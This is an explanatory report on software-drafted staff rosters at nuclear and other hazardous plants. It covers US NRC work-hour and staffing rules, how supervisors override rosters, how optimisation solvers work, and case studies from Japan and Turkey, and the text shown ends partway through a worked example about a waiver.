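# Automated rostering in hazardous plants: supervisor overrides, situational awareness and readiness

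## What a roster decides and what the supervisor needs to know

A roster sets out which person works which shift, in which position, on which day. Nuclear stations, thermal power stations, refineries and similar plants run day and night, so somebody has to draw up a new roster every few weeks and revise it whenever a crew member falls ill. Some employers now use hybrid rostering systems, in which software drafts or checks the roster and a human then reviews, changes and approves it.

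The supervisor's role is easily confused with the roster planner's. The supervisor has authority over the crew on shift, and at a nuclear station is usually the shift manager. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993) describes the shift manager as the senior management representative on shift, who is responsible for safe operation and typically supervises the operations staff directly. The roster planner prepares the roster, often weeks earlier, and may never work a shift with the people on it. Whether automation changes what a supervisor knows depends partly on whether the supervisor or the planner built the roster before the software was introduced.

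### Enough people, qualified and rested

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear station in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up a programme of reforms. One part, *Task I.A.1*, was meant to ensure that the right number of qualified people, fit to work, were on shift at all times. In 1983 the NRC issued a rule on the minimum number of licensed operators, and its later work on staffing also covered overtime, shift length and shift rotation.

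When a site's only reactor is operating, the legal minimum is two senior operators and two operators, which covers licence holders only. The NRC's *Issue 175* describes a notice reminding stations that the rule does not address everyone an event may require, and that some stations had also given their operators firefighting and security duties. A real crew is therefore larger. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives an example of twelve people: a shift manager, a unit supervisor, a technical adviser, two licensed operators at the controls, a fire brigade leader, and six non-licensed operators who work the equipment outside the control room.

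A crew of twelve leaves little room for absences. The fire brigade must have at least five members. One of the six non-licensed operators holds the safe-shutdown post, operating equipment by hand to shut the reactor down during a fire, and may not also fight the fire. If non-licensed operators fill four of the five brigade places, only one of the six is spare, so the station can lose just one before a duty goes uncovered. According to the NRC manual, safe-shutdown duties often determine the minimum crew, especially for non-licensed staff.

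Qualifications also depend on the roster. A US reactor operator keeps an active licence by working at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under instruction before taking the post again. A planner who leaves an operator off watch for a quarter therefore has fewer qualified operators to roster in the next.

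The US Code of Federal Regulations sets numerical limits on working time, such as 16 hours in any 24. Its section *Work hours* also requires a station to arrange shifts so that their length, frequency and sequence do not leave people impaired by fatigue. Software can treat the 16 hours as a limit it may not break, but the broader duty is harder to write as a formula.

### One roster, from draft to sick call

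The clearest example of the drafting stages is a hybrid rostering system that a water-purification office in Suita, Japan, put into routine use in May 2026. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes how it works. The office is easier to roster than a reactor because the roster covers 14 people working between 09:00 and 18:00, a contractor covers the nights, and the staff are trained to do one another's tasks.

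Each month the planner collects and enters leave requests, business trips, training days and committee meetings. The software then chooses everyone's working days and days off, and picks the two people who will staff a branch office each day. It must respect hard limits, including six staff on duty and at least one section chief at the main office. It also tries to satisfy soft preferences, such as having a second manager present, which it may break at a penalty. If no roster meets all the hard limits, the software runs again with a version in which some people may get too few days off, and lists the shortages for the planner to resolve.

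The planner then shows the draft to the staff, revises it and makes a final check. The planner estimates that the monthly job fell from 12–18 hours to about 2–3, though nobody timed it. Most of the saving came from assigning days, which used to take 8–10 hours and now takes one at most. Presenting, revising and checking the draft still takes an hour, compared with one to two before. The planner no longer does a separate check of the entries, which took another one to two hours. Suita has no counterpart to a reactor's shift manager in this process. At a US nuclear station, the shift manager's duties include scheduling the crew's absences, so a supervisor there helps determine the inputs even if a planner assembles the roster.

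A roster starts to go out of date once the planner publishes it. Booker, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Nurse rostering*, interviewed 24 nurses who build rosters at three Australian hospitals. One complained that staff cannot plan their days off six to eight weeks ahead, so shifts have to be swapped and re-entered. Another copied everything from a spreadsheet into a commercial rostering program that did not show her which shifts were short of staff. Plants may see fewer swaps than hospital wards, since fewer people hold each qualification, but any change that nobody enters still leaves the software with a roster that no longer matches the crew.

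At shift handover, the software provides only a list of expected names, and the planner takes no part. The supervisor has to check who has actually come, and at a US station someone must record in writing who holds each function on that shift, including the fire brigade and safe shutdown. The outgoing crew may not leave until others have taken over all their duties. The shift manager then typically leads a briefing on the state of the plant and the priorities for the shift.

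Suppose a non-licensed operator phones in sick an hour before the day shift. The supervisor can keep someone from the night crew on (a holdover) or ring someone at home (a callout). The Nuclear Generation Site Operations Division's *Shift Superintendent's Authority, Responsibilities & Duties* (1985), a procedure from the San Onofre station in California, required the superintendent to use holdovers or callouts to keep the shift adequately manned. If someone already on duty drops out unexpectedly, the crew may fall below the minimum for no more than two hours, and only if the station acts at once to restore it. Software that holds everyone's qualifications and hours can list the people who may lawfully come in, provided its records are current. Someone therefore has to enter any holdover to cover a late colleague, because it counts as working time. The supervisor decides whom to ask, and the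 planner later adjusts the roster for the following days.

### Three kinds of override

An override is any human decision that replaces the software's roster. Its mildest form is a reassignment, which swaps one permitted assignment for another. In the case of the sick operator, the shift manager might move the one spare colleague from routine rounds to the fire brigade, which he is trained for. This breaks no limit, and the software would have accepted the same arrangement if the planner had entered it, but it leaves the crew without a spare.

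A waiver lets a named person work beyond a hard limit for a stated time and reason. Suppose a storm has closed the roads, a cooling pump is failing, and the only operator who can deal with it is about to reach 16 hours. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Waivers and exceptions*, an operations shift manager or a senior site manager must first determine that the extra work is necessary to prevent or mitigate a condition adverse to safety. A supervisor must then assess the operator face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and the station must record the reasons for the waiver. If the operator declares himself too tired to work safely, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Self-declarations* (2008) requires the station to stop him working at once or, if his post cannot be left empty, to find him relief immediately.

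In a stand-down, the opposite case, the supervisor judges a person unfit and removes them from a shift that the software allows. An operator may be within every limit on hours but have been up for two nights with a sick child, and the roster would show nothing wrong. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fatigue assessments*, a station may not conclude that someone is fit merely because their hours are within the limits. When a colleague or supervisor notices that a person on duty is impaired, a trained assessor other than the one who noticed must examine the person face to face. San Onofre's superintendents had a similar but looser duty in 1985, which was to judge their operators' alertness, fatigue and attitude informally and make changes where necessary.

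Of the three, the stand-down depends most on what the supervisor can see for himself. It also creates a vacancy, which he must fill with a reassignment, a callout or conceivably a waiver for somebody else. A supervisor who knows there is no spare operator therefore has a reason to ignore what he sees. The face-to-face requirement may loosen somewhat. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in June 2026 the NRC proposed allowing certain waiver and fatigue assessments by video, with a trained person beside the worker to notice what a camera misses.

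### Situational awareness of a crew

To use any of these powers well, a supervisor needs situational awareness. Johnson's *Human Error and Group Work* quotes the standard definition, set out in 1988 by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. It has three levels: a person notices the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", understands what they mean, and anticipates their status in the near future. Johnson finds the definition rather abstract and warns that the term can become a "catch all" for behaviour that is difficult to explain. Naming the elements the supervisor needs to be aware of addresses both problems.

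For a crew, noticing means knowing who is here, which post each person holds and how long each has worked today and over the past couple of weeks. Understanding means seeing which position is thinly covered. In the crew of twelve, that is the non-licensed operators, even though they are the largest group, so a supervisor who only counts heads will miss it. Anticipating means knowing what happens if one person drops out. The first absence among the non-licensed operators uses up the spare. After a second, the supervisor has to choose between a short fire brigade and an empty safe-shutdown post, unless they already know who lives nearby, holds the right qualification and has slept.

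A screen can display much of this, but even a correct roster adds nothing to the supervisor's awareness until he reads it. The display will also lack anything that nobody has typed in.

Awareness of the crew differs from awareness of the plant's physical state, which includes pumps, valves, alarms, reactor power and equipment out for repair. Stations record the plant's state in logs and tags, which incoming crews review at handover. A supervisor can know either the plant or the crew thoroughly and hardly know the other. But if a valve that normally moves at the push of a button now has to be turned by hand, a crew that was adequate yesterday may be one person short today, and only someone who knows about both the valve and the crew will notice.

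### Two hypotheses about automation

Does a supervisor who can override a roster drafted by software know less about the crew than he would at the same plant with a roster that people built by hand? With the software, does he check the roster less than its reliability warrants, a failing known as automation complacency? When somebody drops out, does he act later or make a worse choice than he would with the handmade roster?

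One hypothesis is that building a roster by hand teaches the builder about the crew, and that automation removes this chance to learn. This is plausible, because someone who moves one name and finds that Thursday's fire brigade is now too small learns that Thursday has little spare cover, and probably who could fill the gap. In Suita, one change could upset several other requirements, so rostering required repeated adjusting and checking, and it relied on one experienced employee who knew the rules. Kobayashi and colleagues saw that reliance as a weakness, because the employee might fall ill or move on, and they expect explicit rules in software to make the knowledge easier to share. They did not measure whether anyone learnt more or less about the staff afterwards.

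Building a roster by hand may also teach a supervisor less than it seems to. The nurses whom Booker and colleagues interviewed said that rostering was mostly a matter of knowing people's likes, dislikes and standing arrangements, which they had learned from a predecessor. This knowledge can help in a crisis, and one manager tried to grant every request because staff would otherwise fail to turn up. But none of the 24 had received training from their employer in how to build a safe shift schedule, and building the roster by hand had not taught one of them who was tired. She told the interviewer that she could not keep track of how more than 50 people were coping.

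The rival hypothesis is that automation gives supervisors more time to watch the plant. Supervisors have limited attention. The San Onofre superintendent had to keep a broad view of conditions, avoid becoming absorbed in one operation when several were in progress, and spend at least 30 minutes of each shift touring the plant. The NRC's reforms after Three Mile Island included a separate item on shift supervisors' administrative duties. Arranging days off takes time away from watching the plant. In Suita, however, automation saved time for the person who prepared the roster, so a shift supervisor would gain time only if he had been preparing it himself.

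The hypotheses can both be true. With automated rostering, a supervisor who used to build the roster might come to know the crew less well and the plant better. Whether that is a good trade would depend on whether a crew problem or a plant problem comes first. If a planner used to build the roster, the supervisor does not lose what building it taught or gain free hours, but may lose a planner who could explain over the phone why someone was rostered for a particular night. Direct evidence is scarce, and no known study has measured a plant supervisor's situational awareness with and without automated rostering.

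## How rostering software works: engineering studies and deployed systems

Rostering software represents a roster as a list of yes-or-no variables, one for each combination of person, day and shift. The variable x(Ana, Friday, night) is 1 if Ana works on Friday night and 0 if she does not. A station with 28 shift staff and three shifts a day needs 28 × 31 × 3 = 2,604 variables for a 31-day month. These have 2 to the power of 2,604 possible combinations, a number with 784 digits, so no computer can try them all.

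A hard limit is an equation or inequality that every acceptable roster must satisfy. The software stops Ana working twice on Friday by requiring her three variables for that day to add up to no more than 1. It puts seven people on Friday night by requiring the 28 variables for that shift to add up to 7. If the post needs a qualification, the sum covers only the people who hold it. Rest rules can link variables from different days. For example, x(Ana, Friday, night) + x(Ana, Saturday, morning) ≤ 1 stops Ana working Saturday morning after a Friday night shift.

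For a soft preference, the software measures how far the roster falls short and multiplies the shortfall by a weight. If the planner would like two managers on duty and the draft has one, the shortfall is 1. The weighted shortfalls add up to a penalty, and a search program called the solver looks for the roster with the lowest penalty among those that meet every hard limit.

The solver searches for the roster with the lowest penalty by fixing a few variables, working out what the hard limits then imply for the others, and backtracking as soon as it reaches a contradiction or establishes that it cannot improve on the best roster so far. It also calculates a lower bound on the penalty of any possible roster. Once the best roster's penalty equals that bound, the solver has proved the roster optimal for the weights somebody chose. With other weights, a different roster might be optimal.

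### One absence too many

Suppose a station must fill one safe-shutdown post on a 12-hour day shift and a 12-hour night shift from Friday to Sunday. Only Ana, Ben and Cal hold the qualification. There are three hard limits: somebody fills the post on every shift, everybody has at least ten hours between shifts, and everybody has one of the three days off. This roster works:

| | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
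|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Ana | Ana | Ben |
| Night | Ben | Cal | Cal |

Three people working two shifts each cover exactly six, so there is no slack. On Thursday evening Cal phones in sick for the whole weekend. The post needs six shifts, but the rule on days off allows Ana and Ben only four between them. The solver can prove that no roster exists by adding up these limits, so it reports that the problem is infeasible, and more computing time will not change the answer.

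The software can stop there and leave the problem to a human, or it can relax a rule that its designers have marked as breakable. If that rule is the day off, either Ana works three day shifts and Ben three night shifts, or the other way round. Both rosters take away two days off, so the solver's choice between them is arbitrary unless another preference favors one. A supervisor who knows that Ben has a newborn at home has a reason to choose. If the designers had made the staffing rule breakable instead, the software would have produced a roster with two empty shifts, so deciding in advance which rule can be broken is a safety decision.

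The best roster may also be one the model cannot produce. Dee, from another crew, requalified for the post yesterday and could take both of Cal's nights without changing anyone's days off. Until somebody enters her qualification, the software cannot assign her, whatever weights it uses.

### The Suita system in detail

The water-purification office in Suita lets other requirements override days off. Kobayashi and colleagues use three yes-or-no variables for each person and day: whether the person is on the roster, whether they count towards the headcount, and whether they are at the branch office. Someone on a training course is on the roster but does not count towards the headcount, because they cannot help with a burst pipe. A plant would also need to distinguish between being on the roster and counting towards the headcount.

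The main test covered 14 staff over 245 days, from May to December 2026. It used 10,290 of these variables, or 20,968 including auxiliary ones, and 51,897 linear constraints. CP-SAT, a solver in Google's OR-Tools software, found a roster and proved it optimal in about 177 seconds on a single personal computer. The test included only ten fixed entries, such as leave or training. A year's real leave would add many more, and a crowded month could be much harder to roster.

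Solving all eight months together matters because some weeks span two months. When Kobayashi and colleagues solved each month separately and joined the results, each monthly roster was optimal on its own, but staff got three days off instead of two in 16 cases, spread over two weeks. The errors appeared only in weeks split between months, because each monthly run treated its part of the week as incomplete and skipped the weekly rule.

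The weights reflect the office's priorities. Each day without a second manager adds 1 point to the penalty, while a one-day deviation from one person's monthly target for weekend days off adds 180,000. Having no second manager on any of the 245 days would add only 245 points, so other things being equal, the software would choose that over the one-day deviation. Kobayashi and colleagues set the weights this way deliberately, after consulting the planner and trying different weights on operational data, and kept a set whose rosters the staff found acceptable.

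This trade-off is reasonable at Suita because eight of the 14 are section chiefs or higher and a hard limit already keeps one of them at the main office. Using the same weights would be reckless at a plant where the second senior person is the one who can relieve an exhausted shift manager. A supervisor reading the finished roster would see that a night was thinly staffed but could not tell how little weight the software had given to the extra cover.

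The program also handles some inputs in unexpected ways. It cautiously leaves a person with half a day's leave out of the headcount for the whole day. But on the day of the monthly group meeting, it counts people as present even if they have leave, training or a business trip on file, because the meeting rule overrides those entries. Approved leave, which the planner enters separately, does count on other days, but the program reads a file of requested days off and does not use it. A planner who did not know this could believe that the roster took those requests into account.

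#### What a relaxed roster proves

If the first run ends without a roster, a second run relaxes the requirement for weekly days off, adding a penalty of a billion points for each missing day off, and keeps every other hard limit. Kobayashi and colleagues call the result a reference roster.

In one experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues moved the monthly meeting from the third Thursday to the third Monday. The solver proved within about 3.7 seconds that no normal roster existed, and the second run took about 244 seconds to find the best relaxed one. That roster gave five people one day off instead of two in the week of 20–26 September, which has three public holidays. Nobody worked this roster, and the researchers did not establish which rules had clashed or whether the shortage of days off had to fall on those five people.

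The software can produce a relaxed roster even when a normal one is possible. The second run also starts if the first reaches its 600-second limit without finding a roster or proving that none exists, or if the model contains an error. After a time-out, there may be a normal roster that the solver has not yet found. The second run may even find a roster with no shortages, which would prove that the normal rules could be met. A planner who takes every relaxed roster as proof of impossibility might ask five people to give up a day off when another ten minutes of computing would have spared them. Anyone approving a relaxed roster needs to know whether the first run proved that no normal roster exists or ran out of time.

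A successful first run can still leave somebody short of days off, because the normal run exempts a person from the weekly rule if holidays and other events leave too few dates on which a day off could fall. The software then recounts every full week and lists the shortages on a checking sheet. If the clash lies elsewhere, for instance between the headcount and people's fixed days off, the second run fails too and the planner gets no new roster.

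#### The checks that disappeared

Part of the planner's estimated time saving came from no longer choosing the pair for the branch office or separately checking the data entered. Dropping the first task seems harmless, because the software can count branch duties better than a person can. Dropping the data check is riskier, because the checking sheets only compare required with actual days off and list the meetings the software has moved, so they would not expose a training day typed against the wrong name. Catching that error now depends on the remaining hour of staff review and final checking, when the person concerned may well notice it but a colleague who relies on them may not.

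Kobayashi and colleagues did not measure the effect of the checking sheets or how long a new planner would take to learn the job. The study covers only daytime staff, so it doesn't address night work or handovers between crews. The time estimates come from one person after a few months of use, and Kobayashi's employer, TransRecog, paid for the system's development. The saving is still plausible, since assigning days by hand is slow and solvers are good at it. But the study only supports a claim about time saved on office work and provides no evidence about safety.

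### Rosters for power stations

Özcan, Varlı and Eren (2017) note in *Hidroelektrik Santrallerde Vardiya Çizelgeleme Problemleri İçin Hedef Programlama Yaklaşımı* that rostering research has concentrated on hospitals and that few studies cover the energy sector. Their own study is unusual because a crew worked the roster it produced. The crew runs a 90-megawatt hydroelectric station in Turkey without a modern remote-control system, so staff operate much of the equipment locally and have more chances to make mistakes. The station's 28 shift staff fall into four grades of seniority. Every eight-hour shift needs seven people, with a minimum number from each grade, and nobody may work more than six days in a row.

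The method is goal programming, in which the solver minimises the distance from a set of targets. One target is an equal number of shifts for people of the same grade. Two others discourage isolated days off and isolated working days. The station wanted less time off between shifts, believing that continuity keeps operators concentrating. US nuclear rules rest on nearly the opposite idea, that breaks protect performance, and software can optimise for either.

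In June and July 2016, the station lost 44 hours of production each month to operators' mistakes. In August the crew worked the software's roster, and Özcan and colleagues report that downtime from operator error fell by 91%, which would leave about four hours.

That striking figure is weak evidence because it compares one month with the two before it, at one station, with no similar station as a control. If June and July were unusually bad, August would probably have improved anyway. Downtime also depends on how long each fault takes to repair, so one avoided mistake could account for much of the difference. Monthly totals also cannot separate the effect of the software's roster from the effect of any changes supervisors made to it, so they give no grounds for thinking that a supervisor should have left the roster alone.

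Özder, Özcan and Eren, in *Staff Task-Based Shift Scheduling Solution with an ANP and Goal Programming Method*, used data from a gas-fired station, whose experts approved the solutions. They report that preparing the monthly roster took much less time and that employees were more satisfied. Expert approval helps check whether a roster looks workable, but it does not test what happens when someone changes the roster at short notice. Özcan, Alakaş and colleagues (2020), in *Kısıt Programlama Ve Hedef Programlama Entegrasyonu İle Vardiya Çizelgelemesi*, combined constraint programming and goal programming to produce an optimal 31-day roster for 28 hydroelectric staff, and treated its even distribution of shifts as satisfying them. None of these stations is nuclear, and none of the reported results isolates the effect of a human override.

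The 2017 study also shows how a rule can change when it is written into a model. It lists the station's requirement as at least one third-grade person on each shift, but describes the constraint as at least two. The stricter version does not harm staffing, but it rules out some rosters that the station would have accepted. An error in the other direction would allow shifts that the station meant to forbid.

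### From legal rule to code

The Turkish station requires 12 hours' rest between shifts. The model enforces this by barring anyone who works a night shift from the next morning or evening shift, and anyone who works an evening shift from the next morning shift. These bans ensure enough rest only if shifts end on time. An operator on two successive evening shifts should have 16 hours between them, but if the supervisor keeps him for five hours after the first, he has only 11, even though the model permits that pair of shifts.

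The online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires US nuclear stations to give workers a break of at least 34 hours in any 9-day period. Programmers must first decide how to count the nine days. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, NRC staff accept 216 hours, counted by the clock, as an alternative to nine days. Stations that use this method must make two checks. At the start of each shift, they must confirm that the roster contains a 34-hour break within the next 216 hours. Before anyone works any period, including overtime, they must also confirm that the person will have had such a break within the 216 hours before that period ends.

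Suppose an operator returns from a long weekend at 07:00 on Monday. He is due to work until 15:00 from Monday to Thursday and until 19:00 on Friday. He has Saturday off, then returns at 07:00 on Sunday for three more eight-hour shifts. The roster passes because his break from Friday evening to Sunday morning lasts 36 hours. If his relief is late on Friday and the supervisor keeps him until 23:00, the break falls to 32 hours and no longer counts.

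The backward check passes on Friday because the long weekend still falls within the previous 216 hours. It also passes on Sunday and Monday but fails on Tuesday, when the station finds that an operator it was counting on may not work. If the software repeats the forward check with the overtime included, it gives the warning on Friday evening, when the supervisor can still easily send the operator home by 21:00, let him start at 09:00 on Sunday, or arrange cover for Tuesday. The NRC staff tell stations to look forward continuously and in real time, and to watch particularly for overtime just before a scheduled break. Software that checks the roster only on the day the planner publishes it does not keep looking forward or watch for such overtime.

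#### What counts as an hour

Adding up work hours is easier than deciding which hours to count. A handover between shifts does not count as work, but if an operator takes over the watch early, his hours start then and not at the rostered time. Phone calls to someone at home do not interrupt a break if they total no more than about 30 minutes. Three ten-minute calls about a faulty valve therefore do not count, but if there is a fourth, the station must count all of them, so someone needs to have recorded the first three.

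The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Managing Personnel Fatigue at Nuclear Power Reactor Sites* (2013), a draft guide from the US industry's trade association, offers three ways to treat a callout. The station can count it as a separate work period if the person has a ten-hour break before and after it. It can add the callout to the shift before or after, in which case the hours in between also count. Or it can issue a waiver for the missing break. An operator who works from 07:00 to 15:00 and returns from 19:00 to 21:00 has worked ten hours, but the second method records 14. The supervisor's screen can therefore show different hours for the same callout, depending on which option someone selected.

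The Nuclear Energy Institute defines a day off as a calendar day on which a person does not start a shift. Someone who works from 19:00 on Friday to 07:00 on Saturday, and starts no other shift on Saturday, therefore has Saturday off despite working for seven hours of it. The roster would correctly show Saturday as "off", but a supervisor could misread this as a full day's rest.

#### The shift that software cut in two

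One station's enquiry to the NRC shows how a programming choice can weaken a rule. US operators must get more days off when their average shift is longer. The station had decided to count any holdover of more than four hours as a new shift, so its software would record an eight-hour shift with six hours of overtime as two shifts, of eight and six hours, instead of one of 14. This would lower the average shift length and could reduce the number of days off required.

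Suppose an operator works five eight-hour shifts in a week and stays six hours late on two of them, for a total of 52 hours. The average over five shifts is 10.4 hours, which puts him in the band for ten-hour shifts under the trade association's guide. If the software counts the two extensions as separate shifts, the average over seven shifts is about 7.4 hours, and he falls into the band for eight-hour shifts, which entitles him to less rest.

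The enquirer had noticed that this might look like "playing games with the calculation" and asked which way to program it. The NRC staff replied that the software must count overtime and the regular hours before it as a single shift. The rules also require a ten-hour break between successive work periods, or eight hours when a crew is changing schedules, so a "second shift" that began immediately would break them anyway. The person who caught the error understood both the rule and the program. A supervisor could hardly have caught it from the roster, because every number there would have looked lawful.

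A schedule can meet one work-hour limit and still break another. Under an alternative method, a station may limit average hours to 54 a week over up to six weeks. The trade association's guide suggests calculating the hours a person may work next week by subtracting their total for the last five weeks from 324. After five weeks of 50 hours, this shortcut allows 74, which is above the separate limit of 72 hours in seven days. A companion page of the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* warns that a 54-hour criterion would not by itself ensure an acceptable schedule.

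These enquiries also describe some of the software used at US nuclear stations. It records time, tracks employees and checks hours against the rules, and none of the enquirers mentions using it to draft a roster. If it does nothing more, a human still builds the roster and may learn from doing so, while relying on the software to catch unlawful hours. The records can have gaps. When contractors arrive less than nine days after working on another station's refuelling outage, the NRC staff expect the new station to find out whether they have had a 34-hour break. If nobody asks, the new station's software may treat them as having worked no recent hours.

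The code also has to be kept up to date. The staff's answers carry a notice that they are not official NRC positions and set no precedent, so a vendor that builds them into a product is relying on informal advice. The regulations may also change. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would add an exception for sequestration, when a station keeps essential staff on site, with its own working-hour controls. Software would then need a second set of limits and a reliable way to tell which set applied. Kobayashi and colleagues say that at Suita, any change in the work rules means revising the model and rechecking its weights and results.

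Language models may make the revising quicker. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to build the mathematical model for a solver. The tool treats choosing shifts and choosing days off as separate problems. It doesn't cover the combined problem of building schedules over several days or weeks, which a plant that runs day and night has to solve. Anyone using such a tool there would also have to check that the mathematical model contained the rule they meant. The Turkish study shows that a model can fail to do so even when no language model is involved.

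### Fatigue models

Fatigue models predict alertness from sleep, time awake and time of day, whereas limits on hours count an hour at noon the same as an hour at four in the morning. Many of these models are based on the two-process model that the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. The first process is sleep pressure, which rises towards a ceiling while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. The second is the body clock, a daily cycle with its low point in the early morning. Predicted alertness is roughly the level of the body-clock cycle minus the sleep pressure.

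In a common form of the model, sleep pressure after t hours awake is 1 − (1 − P) × e^(−t/18), where P is the pressure on waking and 1 is the ceiling. Someone who wakes at 0.2 reaches about 0.67 after 16 hours, whether he is a day worker who got up at 05:00 and is still on site at 21:00 or a night worker who got up at noon and is on site at 04:00. The model also includes the body clock, which lowers alertness at 04:00, so it predicts that the night worker will be less alert, a difference that a simple cap on hours worked would not take into account.

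A rostering program can apply a rule about predicted alertness, like any other rule, as a hard limit or a soft preference. A hard limit excludes any roster in which somebody's predicted alertness falls below a threshold. A soft preference adds a penalty that grows as predicted alertness falls, and the solver weighs this penalty against other preferences, such as those about weekends. Neither the Suita model nor the 2017 hydroelectric model includes a fatigue model. Both cap consecutive working days, and the hydroelectric model adds its rest rule.

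The model's weak point is its input, because a roster records only when people work. Unless someone supplies data on their actual sleep, the model has to infer it from the gaps between shifts, so two operators on identical shifts get identical scores even if they slept differently. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists other causes of fatigue that rosters don't record, including sleep disorders, money worries and prescription drugs.

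Even with better sleep data, individuals would still differ from a model's average prediction. Suppose a model predicts an average alertness of 80 for operators on a certain night shift, and the station regards anything below 70 as unsafe. If individuals vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about one operator in six falls below the threshold, while the screen shows 80 for all of them. A different roster that raised the average to 85 would cut the proportion to about one in 15, which is a good reason to prefer it. Fatigue models are suited to comparing rosters in this way, but they cannot identify which operators will fall below the threshold.

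A supervisor may not find that person easily either. The trade association's guide warns that a casual observer may not notice fatigue, and tells stations to watch for signs such as irritability, forgetfulness and lateness. Still, the supervisor can ask the operator how he slept and act on the answer, whatever the score. A low score is a good reason to ask, but a busy supervisor could easily make the mistake of not asking when the score is high.

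## US nuclear limits on working hours and the record of waivers

Each waiver sets aside a limit on working hours in US federal law, and nuclear stations have had to report how many they use since the current rules took effect in October 2009. The United States therefore has a national record of waivers, but not of reassignments or most stand-downs.

### The limits and whom they cover

The limits apply to five groups: people who operate equipment that matters to public safety, or direct its operation on site; people who maintain that equipment; the fire brigade; armed guards and watch staff; and the chemistry and radiation-protection staff needed for the minimum emergency crew. The petition that led to the rules had asked for limits on everyone with unescorted access to a station's protected area. The industry objected to the cost, and the NRC settled on people with hands-on duties. It later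 considered adding quality-control inspectors but announced in *Fitness-for-Duty Programs* (2015) that it had dropped the idea.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody in these groups may work more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period, 26 hours in any 48-hour period or 72 hours in any seven days. An operator who works from 07:00 to 23:00 on Monday can therefore work at most ten hours on Tuesday. Everyone must also have a ten-hour break between work periods and a 34-hour break in any nine days, which is awkward to program.

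Stations must also control hours over longer periods. The original method sets a minimum number of days off, averaged over a shift cycle of up to six weeks.

| Shift length and duties | Days off per week | Longest average week this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, all duties | 1 | 48 hours |
| 10 hours, all duties | 2 | 50 hours |
| 12 hours, operations, chemistry, radiation protection and fire brigade | 2.5 | 54 hours |
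| 12 hours, maintenance | 2 | 60 hours |
| 12 hours, security | 3 | 48 hours |

The last column follows from the other two. An operator on 12-hour shifts with 2.5 days off a week works 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours.

In 2011 the NRC added the simpler alternative, the 54-hour weekly average, for all five groups. According to the Federal Register (2011), the Nuclear Energy Institute had asked for an average over a calendar quarter instead of six weeks, which would have let stations bunch long weeks together more freely. For people on 12-hour shifts, the 54-hour average is stricter than the old rule for maintenance staff and looser for guards. David Desaulniers, who led the technical work on the rule, said at the NRC's *Briefing on the Implementation of Part 26* (2011) that the original rule gave guards more days off than control-room operators because guards may work alone, while operators have colleagues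 and automatic safety systems to back them up.

A limit on average hours doesn't guarantee days off. The 324 hours allowed over six weeks are enough for four consecutive 72-hour weeks, with 36 hours spread over the last two. An industry representative at the briefing agreed that, in theory, somebody could do some work on 38 of the 42 days. NRC staff accepted the average because a station that has to fill every post around the clock can't give a whole crew two such light weeks. That reasoning is less reassuring for a single person with a scarce qualification, because a planner could bunch that person's hours without emptying the control room.

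The long-run limits loosen for the first 60 days of an outage, when the reactor is shut down for refuelling or repairs. Operators then need only three days off in each 15-day block, guards four, and maintenance staff one day in any seven. The limits of 16, 26 and 72 hours stay in force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* objects to the longer hours, especially at a site where another reactor is still running. The group's representative at the 2011 briefing pointed out that a shutdown is not always the safer time. According to an NRC notice he cited, some plants accumulated about a tenth of their annual at-power risk in essentially one day during refuelling outages, while the cooling water was low.

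### Hours that supervisors could not add up

The days-off rule made supervisors dependent on software even where people still drafted the roster, because every hour of overtime changes the average shift length that determines how many days off are required. Mitch Taggart, a shift manager at the Callaway station in Missouri, spoke at the NRC briefing for the Professional Reactor Operator Society, which represented about 550 of the workers under the rule. He said that a senior operator at one station had come in for an urgent one-hour meeting and did not learn that it had put him in violation until the hour was entered into the tracking software.

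At Callaway, anyone changing a schedule had to use the program, even if they were sure of the answer. A few people learned it well, and everybody else went to them for help. The software specialist at Nine Mile Point, a station in New York State, said that an average guard would find it virtually impossible to work out whether he was within the limits. NRC staff had expected stations to modify their timekeeping software, but had not expected people to need it to check their compliance from day to day.

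The software did not free supervisors to watch the plant either. Taggart described a station where two unit supervisors each spent an hour finding a lawful replacement for an operator who had called in sick, a job that one supervisor used to do in 20 minutes. The increase was mostly due to the complexity of the rule, and doing the new calculation by hand would presumably have taken even longer. But a supervisor who gets a program and a complicated rule at the same time may well have less attention to spare than before.

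NRC commissioner George Apostolakis said that the operator should have known his hours before the meeting, and that a station that feared a software failure should have a second program. A second program would help if the first one crashed, but it would do little for a supervisor who could not tell why the first one had ruled somebody out.

In Taggart's oddest example, several field operators whose station had told them to cancel their overtime took four-hour blocks of holiday during their normal shifts. This shortened their average shift, which reduced the number of days off they needed and let them work extra overtime. Five of them averaged more than 54 hours a week, whereas only one would have done so otherwise. All of them stayed within the limits, so a supervisor checking the software would have seen no violation.

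These witnesses wanted the NRC to replace the days-off rule, so they had reason to present their worst cases. But NRC inspectors, who had no such motive, had also heard that supervisors were spending more time managing hours and less on other supervision. The NRC adopted the 54-hour average five months later, which removed much of the arithmetic for stations that chose it.

### From a failed generator to a signature

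Suppose a maintenance technician, Eva, works from 07:00 to 17:00 on Monday and starts at 07:00 again on Tuesday. At 15:00 on Tuesday, an emergency diesel generator, which would power the reactor's safety equipment if the grid failed, breaks down. Eva is the only person on site who can rebuild the faulty part, and she expects to finish at 01:00. At 23:00 she will reach both the limit of 16 working hours in 24 and, counting Monday's ten hours, the limit of 26 in 48. The station would have to waive both limits for her to finish the repair.

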